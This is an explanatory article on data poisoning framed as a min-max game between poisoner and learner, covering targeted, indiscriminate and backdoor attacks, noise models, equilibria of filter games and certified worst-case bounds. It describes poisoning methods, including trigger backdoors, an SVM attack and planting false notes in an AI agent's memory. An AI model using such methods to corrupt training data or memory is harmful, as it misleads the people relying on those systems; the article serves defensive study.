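# Data poisoning as a min-max game between a poisoner and a learner

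## What is data poisoning, and how is it written as a game?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples from which a machine-learning system learns. The system's developers gather training data, such as 10,000 emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate, and run a training procedure on it to produce a model, which is a function that takes a new email and returns a label. A loss function measures how wrong each prediction is, and the simplest one gives 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Most training procedures search for the model with the smallest average loss on the training data, often using a smoother loss that is easier to minimise. But the developers care about the test loss, which is the average loss on new examples not used in training. With the 0-or-1 loss, this equals the test error, the share of new examples that the model gets wrong.

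A low training loss implies a low test loss only if the training examples resemble the cases that come later. Someone who can add examples to the training data can make them differ, and this access is often easy to get because reviews, web pages and user feedback come from strangers. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, mentions some real cases. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, built to learn language from its users, picked up offensive statements. A group of extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels labeled "Jewish baby strollers" to corrupt Google's image search.

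### Three aims

Indiscriminate poisoning aims to raise the model's overall error on clean test data. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates stop signs from speed-limit signs. The poisoner adds a few training points that rotate the boundary between the two classes, so the classifier labels some stop signs as speed-limit signs.

Targeted poisoning tries to change a model's predictions on one or a few chosen inputs while leaving its other predictions unchanged. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives an example from spam filtering. A spammer plans to send the advertisement "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Some weeks earlier, while the filter is still collecting training data, the spammer sends harmless messages containing the line "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two lines contain the same words,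 so a filter that only counts words cannot tell them apart and learns to treat the advertisement as legitimate mail.

Backdoor poisoning makes a model behave in a way the poisoner chose whenever its input contains a trigger. The poisoner adds training images that contain a small pattern, the trigger, and all have the same false label, so the model learns to associate the pattern with that label. The trained model works normally except on images with the pattern, which it gives the false label. The poisoner needs access to both the training data and the input at test time.

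*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a more recent survey, uses the same three classes but calls the indiscriminate one "untargeted". Some attacks have purposes outside these classes. For example, *Truth Serum* (2022) describes poisoning that makes a model reveal private information about the people in its training data. Most of the theory concerns indiscriminate attacks, because they undermine the basic statistical expectation that more data gives a better model.

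### The parts of the game

The game is between a poisoner, who corrupts part of the training data, and a learner, who chooses the training procedure, including any filter that removes suspicious points beforehand. The security literature usually calls the learner the defender. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) describes one round as follows. First, n clean examples are drawn from a distribution D, which represents the population of cases the model will face. The poisoner looks at these examples and adds more. The learner then trains on all the data. The poisoner tries to maximize the resulting model's test loss, and the learner tries to minimize it.

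The poisoner's budget, η, is the share of the final training set that the poisoner may control. Studies measure it in different ways, and the difference matters when the budget is large. Steinhardt and colleagues use the ratio of poisoned points to clean points, ε, which corresponds to a budget of η = ε/(1 + ε). For example, adding poisoned points equal to 30% of the clean data gives the poisoner about 23% of the final training set.

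The rules must also specify how the poisoner can change the training data. Steinhardt and colleagues let the poisoner only add examples, because anyone can write a product review, but changing stored data requires breaking into the system first. Other models let the poisoner replace clean examples. In a label-flip attack, the poisoner changes only the labels. In a clean-label attack, people or trusted software assign the labels, and the poisoner changes the inputs too slightly for a reviewer to notice.

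Most analyses make the worst-case assumption that the poisoner knows the learner's whole procedure and the clean data. This assumption comes from cryptography, where Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Steinhardt and colleagues apply the principle to training because secrecy is a poor foundation for security and a determined attacker can often reconstruct the hidden details. A poisoner without the real training data can also gather similar data, train a stand-in model, and design the attack against that model. According to Cinà and colleagues, such attacks often work on the real target too.

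There is also a logical reason to assume a fully informed poisoner, since a guarantee that holds against one holds against every less informed poisoner, but not necessarily the other way around. However, the assumption gives a poor estimate of everyday risk. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes attackers who have the test data from those who have only the training data, the model and the training procedure. It reports that existing attacks without test data were weak and often failed on deep neural networks.

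The last part of the game is the payoffs. In the simplest version the game is zero-sum, so the poisoner gains whatever the learner loses. Barreno and colleagues adopt this version to simplify the exposition and say that their arguments extend to other costs. Real poisoners may have narrower aims, like the merchant in one of their examples who wants a filter to block a competitor's sales traffic. The game can include such aims by counting the loss only on the chosen inputs for a targeted attack, or only on inputs with the trigger for a backdoor. Even if the poisoner's true aim is unknown, the zero-sum analysis gives an upper bound on the harm, because it assumes the most harmful poisoning within the budget.

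### The minimax value

These parts combine into one number, the smallest worst-case loss that any learner can guarantee:

V(η) = min_A max_(D,P) E[ L_D( A( P(S) ) ) ]

It reads most easily from the inside out:

- S is the clean sample, n examples from the distribution D.
- P is the poisoner's rule. It takes the clean sample and returns a corrupted one, P(S), within the budget η and the other limits of the game.
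- A is the learner's procedure, filter included. It takes the corrupted sample and returns a model.
- L_D is the test loss of that model on fresh, clean examples from D.
- E is the average over the luck of the draw and over any random choices that the players make.

The maximum is the loss of a given procedure A in its worst case, and the minimum is the smallest such loss over all procedures. When η = 0 there is no poison, so V(0) is just the loss from having a finite sample. The harm due to the poisoner is therefore V(η) − V(0).

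The maximum runs over D as well as P because the learner does not know the population and needs a guarantee for every distribution in some agreed family. If the learner already knew D, the problem would be trivial, because it could write down the best model and ignore the data. Studies of a particular dataset and defence, like that of Steinhardt and colleagues, fix both D and A and take the maximum only over poisonings. In the formula, the learner commits first and the poisoner responds. Whether this order matters is a question about equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

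A small example shows how much can depend on the choice of A. Suppose the task is to estimate the centre of a population from 100 numbers, of which 99 are clean and average 0. The poisoner controls the last one, a budget of 1%. If the poisoner sets it to 1,000, the mean of the sample becomes (99 × 0 + 1,000)/100 = 10. A value of one million moves the mean to 10,000. The poisoner can move the mean as far as it likes this way, so a learner who uses the mean has no finite worst-case error.

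Now suppose the learner takes the median, which for 100 numbers is halfway between the 50th and 51st in order of size. The poisoned value is the largest whether it is 1,000 or one million, so either way it shifts the median by half the gap between two neighbouring clean values. This shift is very small when the clean values near the middle are close together.

Poisoning can still shift the median. If ten of the 100 values are poisoned and all ten are at the top, the median lands at about the 56th percentile of the 90 clean values, and a larger budget pushes it further. When nobody attacks, the median is also a less precise estimate than the mean for bell-shaped data. Barreno and colleagues expect this trade-off from defences generally, because making a procedure more robust in the worst case tends to make it less effective on average.

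### How strong a poisoner? Three noise models

Learning theorists usually call poisoning "noise", and their noise models correspond to different sets of permitted rules P. The mildest of the three models goes back to the statistician Peter Huber. In his contamination model, every training example comes from the mixture (1 − η)D + ηQ, where the poisoner can choose any distribution Q but must choose it before seeing any examples.

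Under malicious noise, chance flips a coin for each example as it arrives. With probability 1 − η the learner receives the clean example, and with probability η the poisoner may put anything in its place. The poisoner has seen the examples so far but not those still to come. (A variant, strong malicious noise, drops this last restriction and shows the poisoner the whole sample, though the coins still decide which examples are open to corruption.)

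Under nasty noise, the poisoner sees the entire clean sample before choosing which examples to corrupt, though the number of corrupted examples follows the same distribution as under malicious noise's coin flips. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the poisoner's extra power to seeing the full sample and being able to remove examples of its choosing. For example, with 1,000 training emails, 30 of them legitimate messages from banks, and a 5% budget, a nasty poisoner can typically remove all 30 and have about 20 corruptions left, so the learner never sees a genuine bank email. Under malicious noise, the coin flips would select only one or two of the 30 on average.

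For the same η, a malicious poisoner can imitate the one in Huber's model by drawing each replacement from Q, and a nasty poisoner can imitate a malicious one by picking examples at random. The minimax value is therefore at least as high under malicious noise as under Huber's model, and at least as high under nasty noise as under malicious noise.

How much the strongest poisoner can harm the learner depends on the learner's computing time. Blanc and colleagues point out that a learner with unlimited time can search every candidate rule for the one that agrees with the most data, and that this keeps the error within a constant multiple of η under both malicious and nasty noise, given enough data and a class of rules that is learnable without noise. But the search usually takes far too long. Formally, an algorithm is usually called efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running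 time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. A search whose work doubles with each additional feature is not efficient in this sense, and with 100 features it needs about 10^30 steps.

### Origins

Learning theorists were studying adversaries before anyone was much worried about attacks. Valiant (1985), in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, mainly studied which logical rules a machine can learn in polynomial time. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, credit Valiant with starting the study of malicious errors, in which each example is corrupted with a fixed probability and an adversary may choose how. They were thinking of an occasionally faulty teacher or an unreliable transmission line, and used an adversary to avoid assuming that the errors are well behaved.

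They gave this adversary unlimited computing power and knowledge of the true rule, the distributions, and the current internal state of the learning algorithm. They then asked what rate of error a learner can tolerate, both for any learner and for learners that run in polynomial time. For some classes of rules, the two rates are the same. Because the model put no limit on the poisoner's computing time, they did not consider how much of it the poisoner would need.

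By the 2000s there were real systems to attack. Barreno and colleagues describe an attack on Polygraph, a program that learned to recognise computer viruses from examples. The attacker put irrelevant features into every virus in the training data, so the program learned to treat those features as necessary and missed later viruses that lacked them. Their 2010 paper gave a taxonomy of such attacks and modelled the contest as a game in which the defender chooses a learning procedure and the attacker then chooses how to influence the training data.

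In 2012 Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, showed how to compute a training point that damages a support vector machine, a widely used classifier that separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin. They trained it on 100 images to tell apart two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. To attack it, they add one image with the wrong label and compute how small changes to its pixels would alter the trained boundary. They then move the pixels in the direction that most increases the loss on a separate set of 500 images, retrain, and repeat until the gain is negligible. In the runs they show, this single image raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%, well above the error when the image was mislabeled but its pixels were unchanged.

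The learner in these experiments had no filter, the training sets were tiny, and results varied a lot from run to run. The attack also assumes that the poisoner controls the label, which isn't true where trusted people do the labelling. However, the method finds only a local peak of the loss, a point from which no small change to the image does more harm. A very different image might do more, so the error the attack reaches is a lower bound on the worst case.

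## Who moves first, and does the game have an equilibrium?

In the formula for the minimax value, the learner commits to a procedure before the poisoner corrupts the data. Many papers on poisoning attacks instead describe the poisoner moving first and the learner responding. The two descriptions are compatible because the learner makes two separate choices in each round.

### Three stages in one round

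1. The learner picks a procedure, for example "remove every point that lies too far from the centre of its class, then fit a support vector machine to the rest".
2. The poisoner corrupts the data.
3. The procedure runs on the corrupted data and outputs a model, which means that it settles the values of the model's parameters.

The learner first chooses a training procedure, and a fully informed poisoner designs the poison with that procedure in mind. The learner then fits its parameters to the corrupted data, so it is both leader and follower. Papers that call the learner the follower usually take the procedure as given and study only the last two stages, poisoning and fitting. Biggio and colleagues did this when they computed a harmful image for a support vector machine with a fixed training procedure.

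A game with a leader and a follower is a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described such games in 1934. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* writes the last two stages as a Stackelberg game with the poisoner in the lead:

max_{D_p} L(D_val, w*), where w* = argmin_w L(D_tr ∪ D_p, w)

Here D_tr is the clean training data, D_p is the set of poisoned points, and D_val is a separate set of clean examples that stands in for the test data. L(D, w) is the average loss of a model with parameters w on the dataset D. In the right-hand part, the learner finds the parameters w* with the smallest loss on the clean and poisoned points together. In the left-hand part, the poisoner tries to make that trained model perform as badly as possible on clean examples.

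This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem with another one inside it. To judge a candidate set of poisoned points, the poisoner must first work out which model the learner would train on it. A later section covers how much computation this takes. If we also include the learner's choice of training procedure, the problem gains a third, outer level, where the learner looks for the procedure with the smallest worst-case loss.

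The order of play depends on what each player knows, so it can differ from the order in time. Poison enters the dataset before the filter runs, but Ou (2020), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Defence Algorithms Against Data Poisoning Attack*, treats the two choices as simultaneous because the learner cannot read the poisoner's strategy off the contaminated data and the poisoner cannot foresee the filter's threshold. If the poisoner does know the threshold, as Kerckhoffs's principle assumes, the learner is the leader.

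### Why the payoffs need not sum to zero

In the bilevel problem, the learner minimises the loss on the training data, including the poison, while the poisoner maximises the loss on clean data. These losses differ, so one player's gain is not the other's loss. For example, a poisoned point can have a very high training loss and barely change the model's predictions on clean examples, while another can be easy to fit and still shift the boundary between two classes.

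Some attacks avoid the bilevel problem by using the training loss as the objective for both players, which turns the problem into max_{D_p} min_w L(D_tr ∪ D_p, w). This zero-sum version is much easier to optimise, but raising the training loss may not raise the test error, which is what the poisoner wants. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* compares attacks on the two versions using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with poisoned points equal to 3% of the clean training data. The zero-sum attack lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, by 2.55 percentage points, but the accuracy of a convolutional neural network rose by 0.42 points. The paper's own bilevel attack lowered the two accuracies by 2.79 and 1.11 points. The two attacks also use different algorithms, so the choice of payoff may not explain the whole difference.

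Costs can also keep the game from being zero-sum. A poisoner may pay for fake accounts and a learner may pay people to inspect data, and neither payment goes to the other player.

When the learner chooses a procedure, such as a filter, it cares about the test loss on clean data, which an indiscriminate poisoner wants to raise. The game over procedures can therefore be zero-sum, apart from such costs, even though the game over parameters is not.

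### A small game without a pure equilibrium

In a zero-sum game, if the learner moves first, the result is the min-max, the smallest worst-case loss among the learner's options. If the poisoner moves first and the learner sees the poisoner's choice, the result is the max-min, the largest loss the poisoner can force when the learner responds as well as possible.

The max-min is never larger than the min-max. To see why, suppose the learner and the poisoner each play the option that would be best if they had to move first. The resulting loss is at most the min-max, which is the highest loss any poison can cause against the learner's option. It is also at least the max-min, which is the lowest loss the learner can achieve against the poisoner's option. If the max-min and the min-max are equal, the two options form an equilibrium.

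An invented example shows how they can differ. The learner chooses between a strict filter and a loose one. The poisoner can place its points near the genuine data, where they are hard to remove, or far away, where they do more damage if the filter keeps them. The table gives the test error in percent.

| | Near poison | Far poison |
|---|---|---|
| Strict filter | 6 | 4 |
| Loose filter | 3 | 9 |

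If the learner leads, the strict filter has a worst case of 6 and the loose filter has a worst case of 9, so the learner picks the strict one and the min-max is 6. If the poisoner leads with near poison, the learner answers with the loose filter and gets 3. If the poisoner leads with far poison, the learner answers with the strict filter and gets 4. The poisoner prefers far poison, so the max-min is 4.

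The game has no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which neither player randomises, because one player always gains by switching. If the learner uses the strict filter, the poisoner prefers near poison. The learner then prefers the loose filter, so the poisoner switches to far poison, and the learner returns to the strict filter.

Papers also use the term "Stackelberg equilibrium" for the best outcome a leader can get, which always exists in a game with finitely many options. Here it is the strict filter with near poison, at 6%. This is not a saddle point, because the learner would gain by switching to the loose filter once the poisoner had settled on near poison.

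The learner can also randomise, using the strict filter with probability q and the loose one otherwise. The expected error is then 6q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 3q against near poison and 4q + 9(1 − q) = 9 − 5q against far poison. The learner minimises the larger of the two by making them equal, at q = 0.75, where both are 5.25%. If the poisoner uses near poison with probability p, the expected error is 4 + 2p against the strict filter and 9 − 6p against the loose one. These are equal at p = 0.625, again at 5.25%. Neither player can gain by deviating alone, so the two mixed strategies are an equilibrium and the value of the game is 5.25%.

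John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many options has such a value once both players may randomise. The learner loses nothing by moving first in the mixed game. It can even publish the figure of 0.75, as long as it keeps the result of each draw secret. This fits Kerckhoffs's principle, with the draw as the key.

### A filter with a continuous range of strengths

Real filters have more than two settings. Ou and Samavi (2019), in *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analysed a game in which the learner chooses a radius θ and removes every point farther than θ from the centre of the genuine data. The poisoner has N points and chooses how far from the centre to place each one. A point at distance r does damage E(r), which grows with r, unless the filter removes it. The filter also removes genuine points, which causes a loss Γ(θ) that grows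 as the radius shrinks. The learner's total loss is the damage from the surviving poison plus Γ(θ). The game is zero-sum, so the poisoner also gains when the filter removes genuine points.

Their argument against a pure equilibrium follows the players' best replies. If the learner fixes a filter radius, the poisoner does best to put all its points just inside it. The learner then shrinks the radius slightly, which removes all the poison and only a few genuine points. The poisoner moves its points further in, and the learner shrinks the radius again. This continues until removing the poison would also remove so many genuine points that the learner does better to keep the poison. The filter then removes only genuine points, so the learner drops it. The poisoner can then move its points out to the far edge of the space, and the cycle starts again.

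A pure equilibrium is possible only if two distances from the centre coincide. The first, T_a, is the distance below which the poisoner has no reason to attack, because poison very close to the centre does no damage. The second, T_d, is the distance at which the learner stops wanting to tighten the filter. If the two are equal, both players lose their incentive at the same point. Ou and Samavi claim in their abstract to prove that no pure equilibrium exists, but their formal proposition is only that one is "very unlikely to exist", because they regard an exact match as very rare.

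Ou's later thesis states the condition exactly and finds a case that seems to meet it. The filter in that case uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, to fit its boundary to the shape of the data. On images of the digits 1 and 7, removing 30% of the points made the poisoning almost harmless with little loss of accuracy. A pure equilibrium is a good sign for the learner here because it means the filter can neutralise the attack with an acceptable loss of accuracy.

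According to both works, every version of the game has a mixed equilibrium. The payoffs jump at the radius, because a point just inside it does its full damage and a point just outside does none. The proof therefore uses a theorem for games with jumps, which the economist Philip Reny published in 1999. The theorem's main condition is that each player can protect almost all of its payoff with a small adjustment when the opponent moves slightly. The filter game meets this condition if the harm from losing genuine points changes smoothly with the radius.

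In the learner's equilibrium mix, every radius r in use must give the poisoner the same expected damage, which is the damage E(r) times the probability that a point placed there survives. If a point at the outer of two radii does twice the damage of one at the inner radius, it must survive half as often. Ou and Samavi's approximate algorithm fixes the number of radii, uses this condition to find their probabilities, and adjusts the radii step by step to lower the expected loss.

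Ou reports a test on Spambase, a dataset of 4,601 emails, with a poisoner who could manipulate 20% of the training data. A support vector machine reached 84.8% accuracy with the best single radius, 85.6% with a mix of two radii, and 86.1% with three. Adding more radii, up to five, made little difference.

This is weak evidence for mixing. The test set had 1,381 emails, so the gain of 1.3 points is about 18 emails, and the sampling error of one such accuracy figure is about one point. The damage and cost curves also came from runs with single filters. The two mixes also seem unlikely to both be near the equilibrium, because they imply different damage ratios for almost the same two boundaries. The mix of two used filters that remove 5.8% and 15.7% of the data, with probabilities of 51.2% and 48.8%. For this mix to be an equilibrium, the condition above requires a point at the looser boundary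 to do 1/0.512 ≈ 1.95 times as much damage as one at the stricter boundary. The mix of three used filters that remove from 5.8% to 16.3%, with nearly equal probabilities, which requires a ratio of about 3 between the loosest and strictest boundaries.

Ou ran further tests in which the learner sets the filter using clean data collected earlier. The score was the model's accuracy minus 0.2 percentage points for every 1% of genuine data that the filter removed. Mixing had a higher printed score than the best single filter in all four comparisons, by 0.1 to 0.8 points, but two of the printed scores do not follow from this rule. If the printed accuracies and removal rates are right, mixing won only two comparisons. On Spambase, the best single PCA filter had an accuracy of 88.8% and removed 8.7% of the genuine points, so its score should be 88.8 − 0.2 × 8.7 ≈ 87.1. The printed score is 86.2, just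 below the mixed defence's 86.3. A similar correction on the digit images, for the filter that uses plain distance from the centre, also puts the single filter ahead.

### Games that do have an equilibrium

#### Huber's saddle point

In 1964 Huber found a saddle point for estimating the centre of a bell-shaped population under his contamination model. He assumed that the contaminated distribution is symmetric around the true centre, and he measured loss by the variance of the estimate in large samples.

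The learner's equilibrium strategy is a compromise between the mean and the median. It treats values near the centre as the mean does, but caps the influence of any value more than k standard deviations away. At equilibrium, the poisoner puts all the contamination beyond that cap, arranged so that the data as a whole has a bell-shaped middle and heavier tails. For η = 5%, k is about 1.4. The estimator's variance is then at most about 1.26 times the mean's variance on clean data, and only about 1.05 times if the data is clean.

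Neither player can improve on this. Every contaminated value already has the maximum influence the cap allows, so moving it elsewhere cannot raise the variance. The capped estimator is the maximum-likelihood estimator for the distribution the poisoner has produced, so no other standard estimator has a lower large-sample variance on it.

The learner does not need to randomise, partly because the poisoner picks a whole distribution and any average of two permitted distributions is also permitted, so the poisoner's options already include mixtures. The other reason is that the cap works gradually, whereas the filter game has a sharp cutoff and the poisoner can place points just inside it. Symmetry also matters, because without it the poisoner could push the estimate to one side by an amount that more data would not reduce, and the variance would no longer measure the harm.

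Huber's result also assumes that the poisoner acts before the sample is drawn. *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (2022) calls this kind of poisoner "oblivious". The result does not cover an "adaptive" poisoner, which corrupts the sample itself.

#### Attack and defence with costs

*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which both players can also choose not to act. In federated learning, many devices train models on their own data and share only the models. Here the devices are vehicles that learn to recognise false safety messages. The poisoner takes over some of the vehicles and alters harmless messages to resemble malicious ones, but keeps their "harmless" label. The shared model then learns to let such malicious messages through. The defence looks for messages that do not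 fit their labels, and relabels or removes them.

The poisoner either attacks or does not, and the learner either defends or does not. Let r_A be the attack's success rate without the defence and r_D the lower rate with it, so the defence is worth Δ = r_A − r_D. Attacking costs c_A and defending costs c_D, in the same units. The costs decide which equilibrium the game has:

- The poisoner attacks and the learner defends if c_A ≤ r_D and c_D ≤ Δ.
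- The poisoner attacks and the learner does not defend if c_A ≤ r_A and c_D ≥ Δ.
- The poisoner does not attack and the learner does not defend if c_A ≥ r_A.
- Both randomise if r_D < c_A < r_A and 0 < c_D < Δ. The poisoner then attacks with probability c_D/Δ, and the learner defends with probability (r_A − c_A)/Δ.

In the last case, attacking is worthwhile only if the learner doesn't defend, and defending is worthwhile only if the poisoner attacks, so the players keep switching as in the example with two filters. Suppose attacks succeed 80% of the time without the defence and 20% with it, so the defence lowers the success rate by Δ = 0.6. Suppose also that attacking subtracts 0.5 from the poisoner's payoff and defending subtracts 0.3 from the learner's. At equilibrium, the poisoner attacks with probability one half and the learner defends with the same probability.

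An equilibrium exists here because each player has finitely many options. John Nash proved in 1950 that every such game, zero-sum or not, has at least one equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. Without the two costs, this game would be zero-sum, and the poisoner would always attack and the learner always defend. Sagduyu and colleagues vary the costs over a range rather than estimating them for real attackers, so their results show how the equilibrium depends on the costs but not which equilibrium to expect on the road.

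#### Threshold detectors

*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) studies a related attack on AI agents that store notes in an external memory for later use. The poisoner plants false notes in this memory rather than in the training data. To do harm, a planted note must resemble the queries that the poisoner wants it to be retrieved for. The detector measures this resemblance and rejects any note that scores above a threshold. The defender moves first by committing to a threshold, and wants to keep both successful attacks and false alarms low.

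Gowda claims that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists if the threshold must lie in a closed and bounded range. A continuous function always reaches its minimum on such a range, but the defender's loss can jump, and the printed proof doesn't show that it still reaches a minimum. The proof establishes upper semicontinuity, which guarantees a maximum, when it needs lower semicontinuity, which guarantees a minimum. It also omits false alarms, and without them the problem is trivial because the strictest threshold is always best.

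If false alarms count against the defender, a best threshold may not exist. For example, if the most dangerous note scores exactly 0.8 and the detector rejects only scores above the threshold, the note gets in at a threshold of 0.8 but is rejected at any lower one. If false alarms fall steadily as the threshold rises, the defender does best by setting it as close to 0.8 as possible without reaching it. A threshold of 0.7999 is better than 0.799, but one even closer to 0.8 is better still. This hardly matters in practice, because the defender can get as close to the best result as it likes. An exact optimum requires a further assumption, such as a finite list of thresholds.

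#### Who pays for deleted data

Fu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks*, also study a filter but reach a different result from Ou and Samavi. In their one-round game, the poisoner plays soft or hard by choosing mild or extreme values, and the data collector plays soft or hard by trimming a little or a lot. Hard trimming removes all the poison, and the only pure equilibrium is for both to play hard. Both would be better off if both played soft, because the collector would keep more genuine data and the poisoner would get some poison through.

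A zero-sum game cannot have such a shared interest. It arises here because deleting genuine data lowers only the collector's payoff, whereas Ou and Samavi count the same loss as a gain for the poisoner. Which assumption is right depends on the poisoner's aim. Someone who wants the model to fail benefits when the filter deletes good data, but a seller who wants a product to rank higher may not care. When collection goes on for many rounds with no known end, Fu and colleagues propose that the collector trim softly as long as the poisoner stays mild, and punish extreme values with hard trimming.

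### When the adversary acts after training

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) also uses a min-max formula, but it addresses a different threat. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, set out the contrast. In DRO the training data are sound, and the danger is that conditions change after the learner has chosen a model. The learner solves

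min_w max_{Q ∈ B} E_Q[ loss of w ]

where B is a set of distributions close to the training data, and E_Q is the average over cases drawn from Q. The adversary sees the finished parameters w and picks the worst distribution in B for them. This would suit a spam filter whose developers expect spammers to change their wording once it is in use. *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (2024) makes the same division and gives adversarial examples as a case of the later kind of attack, in which someone with full access to a trained model designs inputs that it gets wrong.

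In poisoning, the training data are corrupt and the test cases are clean. Poisoning and DRO can call for opposite reactions to an unusual point. In the earlier example, a single value of 1,000 raised the mean of 100 numbers to 10. Suppose the other 99 values are all 0, and the learner uses the mean as its estimate because it minimises the average squared error. Suppose also that a DRO adversary may change the weight of each value from 1% to anything between 0 and 2%. The adversary doubles the weight of the value 1,000, which has the largest error, and the learner's best response is to move the estimate to 20. If a poisoner planted that value, DRO has doubled the damage. A learner who suspects poison would lower its weight instead, and removing it brings the estimate back to 0.

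Blanchet and colleagues therefore call DRO pessimistic and robust statistics optimistic. A robust statistician considers the clean datasets that could lie behind the contaminated one and chooses the dataset and parameters that together give the smallest loss, which is a min-min problem. The risk is that this procedure may discard a genuine but rare case because it fits badly.

They also describe robust statistics as closer to a max-min game, because the data is already contaminated when the statistician computes an estimate. This corresponds to the last two of the three stages. In their formula, the statistician chooses the best estimation rule for the particular contamination the adversary has picked. A learner who must choose the rule before knowing the contamination may do worse, just as the learner in the two-filter example gets 4% when it moves second and 6% when it moves first.

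### What is an equilibrium worth in practice?

If the error rates in the table are right and the draw stays secret, the mixed strategy in the two-filter game keeps the learner's expected error at or below 5.25% whatever the poisoner does. This limit applies only to the average. A learner who trains once still has a 25% chance of using the loose filter, and far poison would then cause an error of 9%. Ou notes that the average matters more when a system retrains regularly, because the learner then plays the game many times.

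An equilibrium of a game that is not zero-sum gives no such guarantee, because it depends on predicting what the other player wants. In the vehicle game, how often the learner should defend depends on the poisoner's costs, which the learner can hardly observe. In the example where each player acts half the time, the learner expects to lose 0.4. But if an attack really costs the poisoner 0.3 instead of 0.5, the poisoner does best by attacking every time. The learner then loses 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.3) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65 on average, when defending every time would have limited the loss to 0.5.

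Wrong payoffs can also make a zero-sum mix perform worse than a single filter. Suppose the learner believes that far poison causes an error of 9% against the loose filter, but the true figure is 13%. A mix that uses the strict filter with probability 0.75 then has an expected error of 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 13 = 6.25% against far poison, which is worse than the 6% that the strict filter guarantees alone. The mix is better than the strict filter only if the true figure is below 12%. If the learner knew the true figure, it would use the strict filter five times out of six and get 5.5%, so randomising could still help. That figure is hard to estimate because the learner would need to know the worst attack that can get through the filter.

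The poisoner might also discover the threshold the learner drew, for example by guessing how the software generates its random numbers, or by submitting harmless test points and watching which ones the filter keeps. Fu and colleagues assume that the poisoner knows the previous round's threshold. This knowledge is a serious problem if the learner draws once and keeps the same filter, but if the learner draws again each round, the old threshold doesn't help predict the new one.

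If the poisoner always learns the draw, it answers the strict filter with near poison and the loose filter with far poison. The expected error of the 0.75 mix is then 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 9 = 6.75%, so the learner would do better to announce the strict filter and accept an error of 6%. If the draw leaks with probability λ, the mix has an expected error of 5.25 + 1.5λ percent, which reaches 6% when λ is one half. The 0.75 mix is still the learner's best choice up to that point, and beyond it the learner should always use the strict filter. Secrecy has a different value under targeted attack, where a randomised learner can have an advantage that no fixed learner has (see the section on the least possible damage).

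## How can the worst case be computed for a given defence?

The entries in a table of filters against poison are worst-case errors. Trying out attacks cannot establish them, because an eleventh attack may succeed after ten have failed. A learner needs an upper bound, an error that no attack within the budget can exceed. An attack that comes close to the bound is also useful, because the true worst case lies between the error it causes and the bound. Steinhardt and colleagues compute both the bound and such an attack for a learner that filters its data and then fits a linear classifier.

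### From the test loss to M

The points that the filter lets through form the feasible set, F. Steinhardt and colleagues combine two filters. A sphere filter removes every point that lies too far from the centroid of its class, which is the average of the points with that label. A slab filter projects each point onto the line through the two class centroids and removes those that land too far from their own centroid. For now, suppose that the poisoner cannot change F. This is true of a filter that accepts only documents made of permitted words, and of an "oracle" filter that uses the true centroids. Nobody can build the oracle filter, but if it fails, a real filter of the same kind will probably fail too.

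The poisoner wants to maximise the test loss of the model that the learner fits to the filtered data. This is the bilevel problem again, and it is hard to solve. Steinhardt and colleagues replace it with an easier problem in three steps:

1. They replace the test loss with the average loss on the clean training data. The two are close if the sample is large and the learner limits the size of the model's parameters. Without such a limit, a poisoner might cause overfitting, where the model does well on the clean training examples and badly on new ones.
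2. They add the loss on the poisoned points. A loss is never negative, so this can only raise the total.
3. They assume that the learner trains on all the clean data, although the filter really removes some of it. This changes little if the filter is not too aggressive.

The result is the quantity M:

M = max_{D_p ⊆ F} min_w [ L_c(w) + (1/n) Σ_{z ∈ D_p} ℓ(w, z) ]

Here L_c(w) is the average loss of a model with parameters w on the n clean points, ℓ(w, z) is its loss on a single point z, and D_p is the set of εn poisoned points. Adding the loss on the poisoned points gives a true upper bound, but the other two steps are approximations, so a bound on M is only an approximate bound on the test loss.

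### Swapping min and max

In the formula for M, the poisoner has to choose thousands of points together while anticipating how the model will adapt to them. If the learner has to commit to w first, the poisoner can only gain, because a max-min is never larger than the corresponding min-max. This gives

M ≤ min_w U(w), where U(w) = L_c(w) + ε max_{z ∈ F} ℓ(w, z)

Once w is fixed, each poisoned point adds its own loss to the total and doesn't affect the loss of the others. The poisoner therefore does best by putting every poisoned point at the point in F where the loss is highest. There are εn copies, each with weight 1/n, so the sum over poisoned points reduces to a single term, ε times that loss.

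Finding one worst point is much easier than finding thousands. Steinhardt and colleagues train a support vector machine, which uses the hinge loss. This loss is zero for a point that is on the correct side of the boundary by at least a set margin, and it grows linearly as the point moves from there towards the wrong side and past the boundary. The worst point is therefore the one inside both the sphere and the slab that lies farthest on the wrong side, and standard software can find it.

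Their algorithm repeats the following round εn times:

1. Find the feasible point with the highest loss under the current model, and add it to the attack.
2. Compute U for the current model, and keep the smallest value so far, U*.
3. Change the model's parameters a little to lower the loss on the clean data and the new point.

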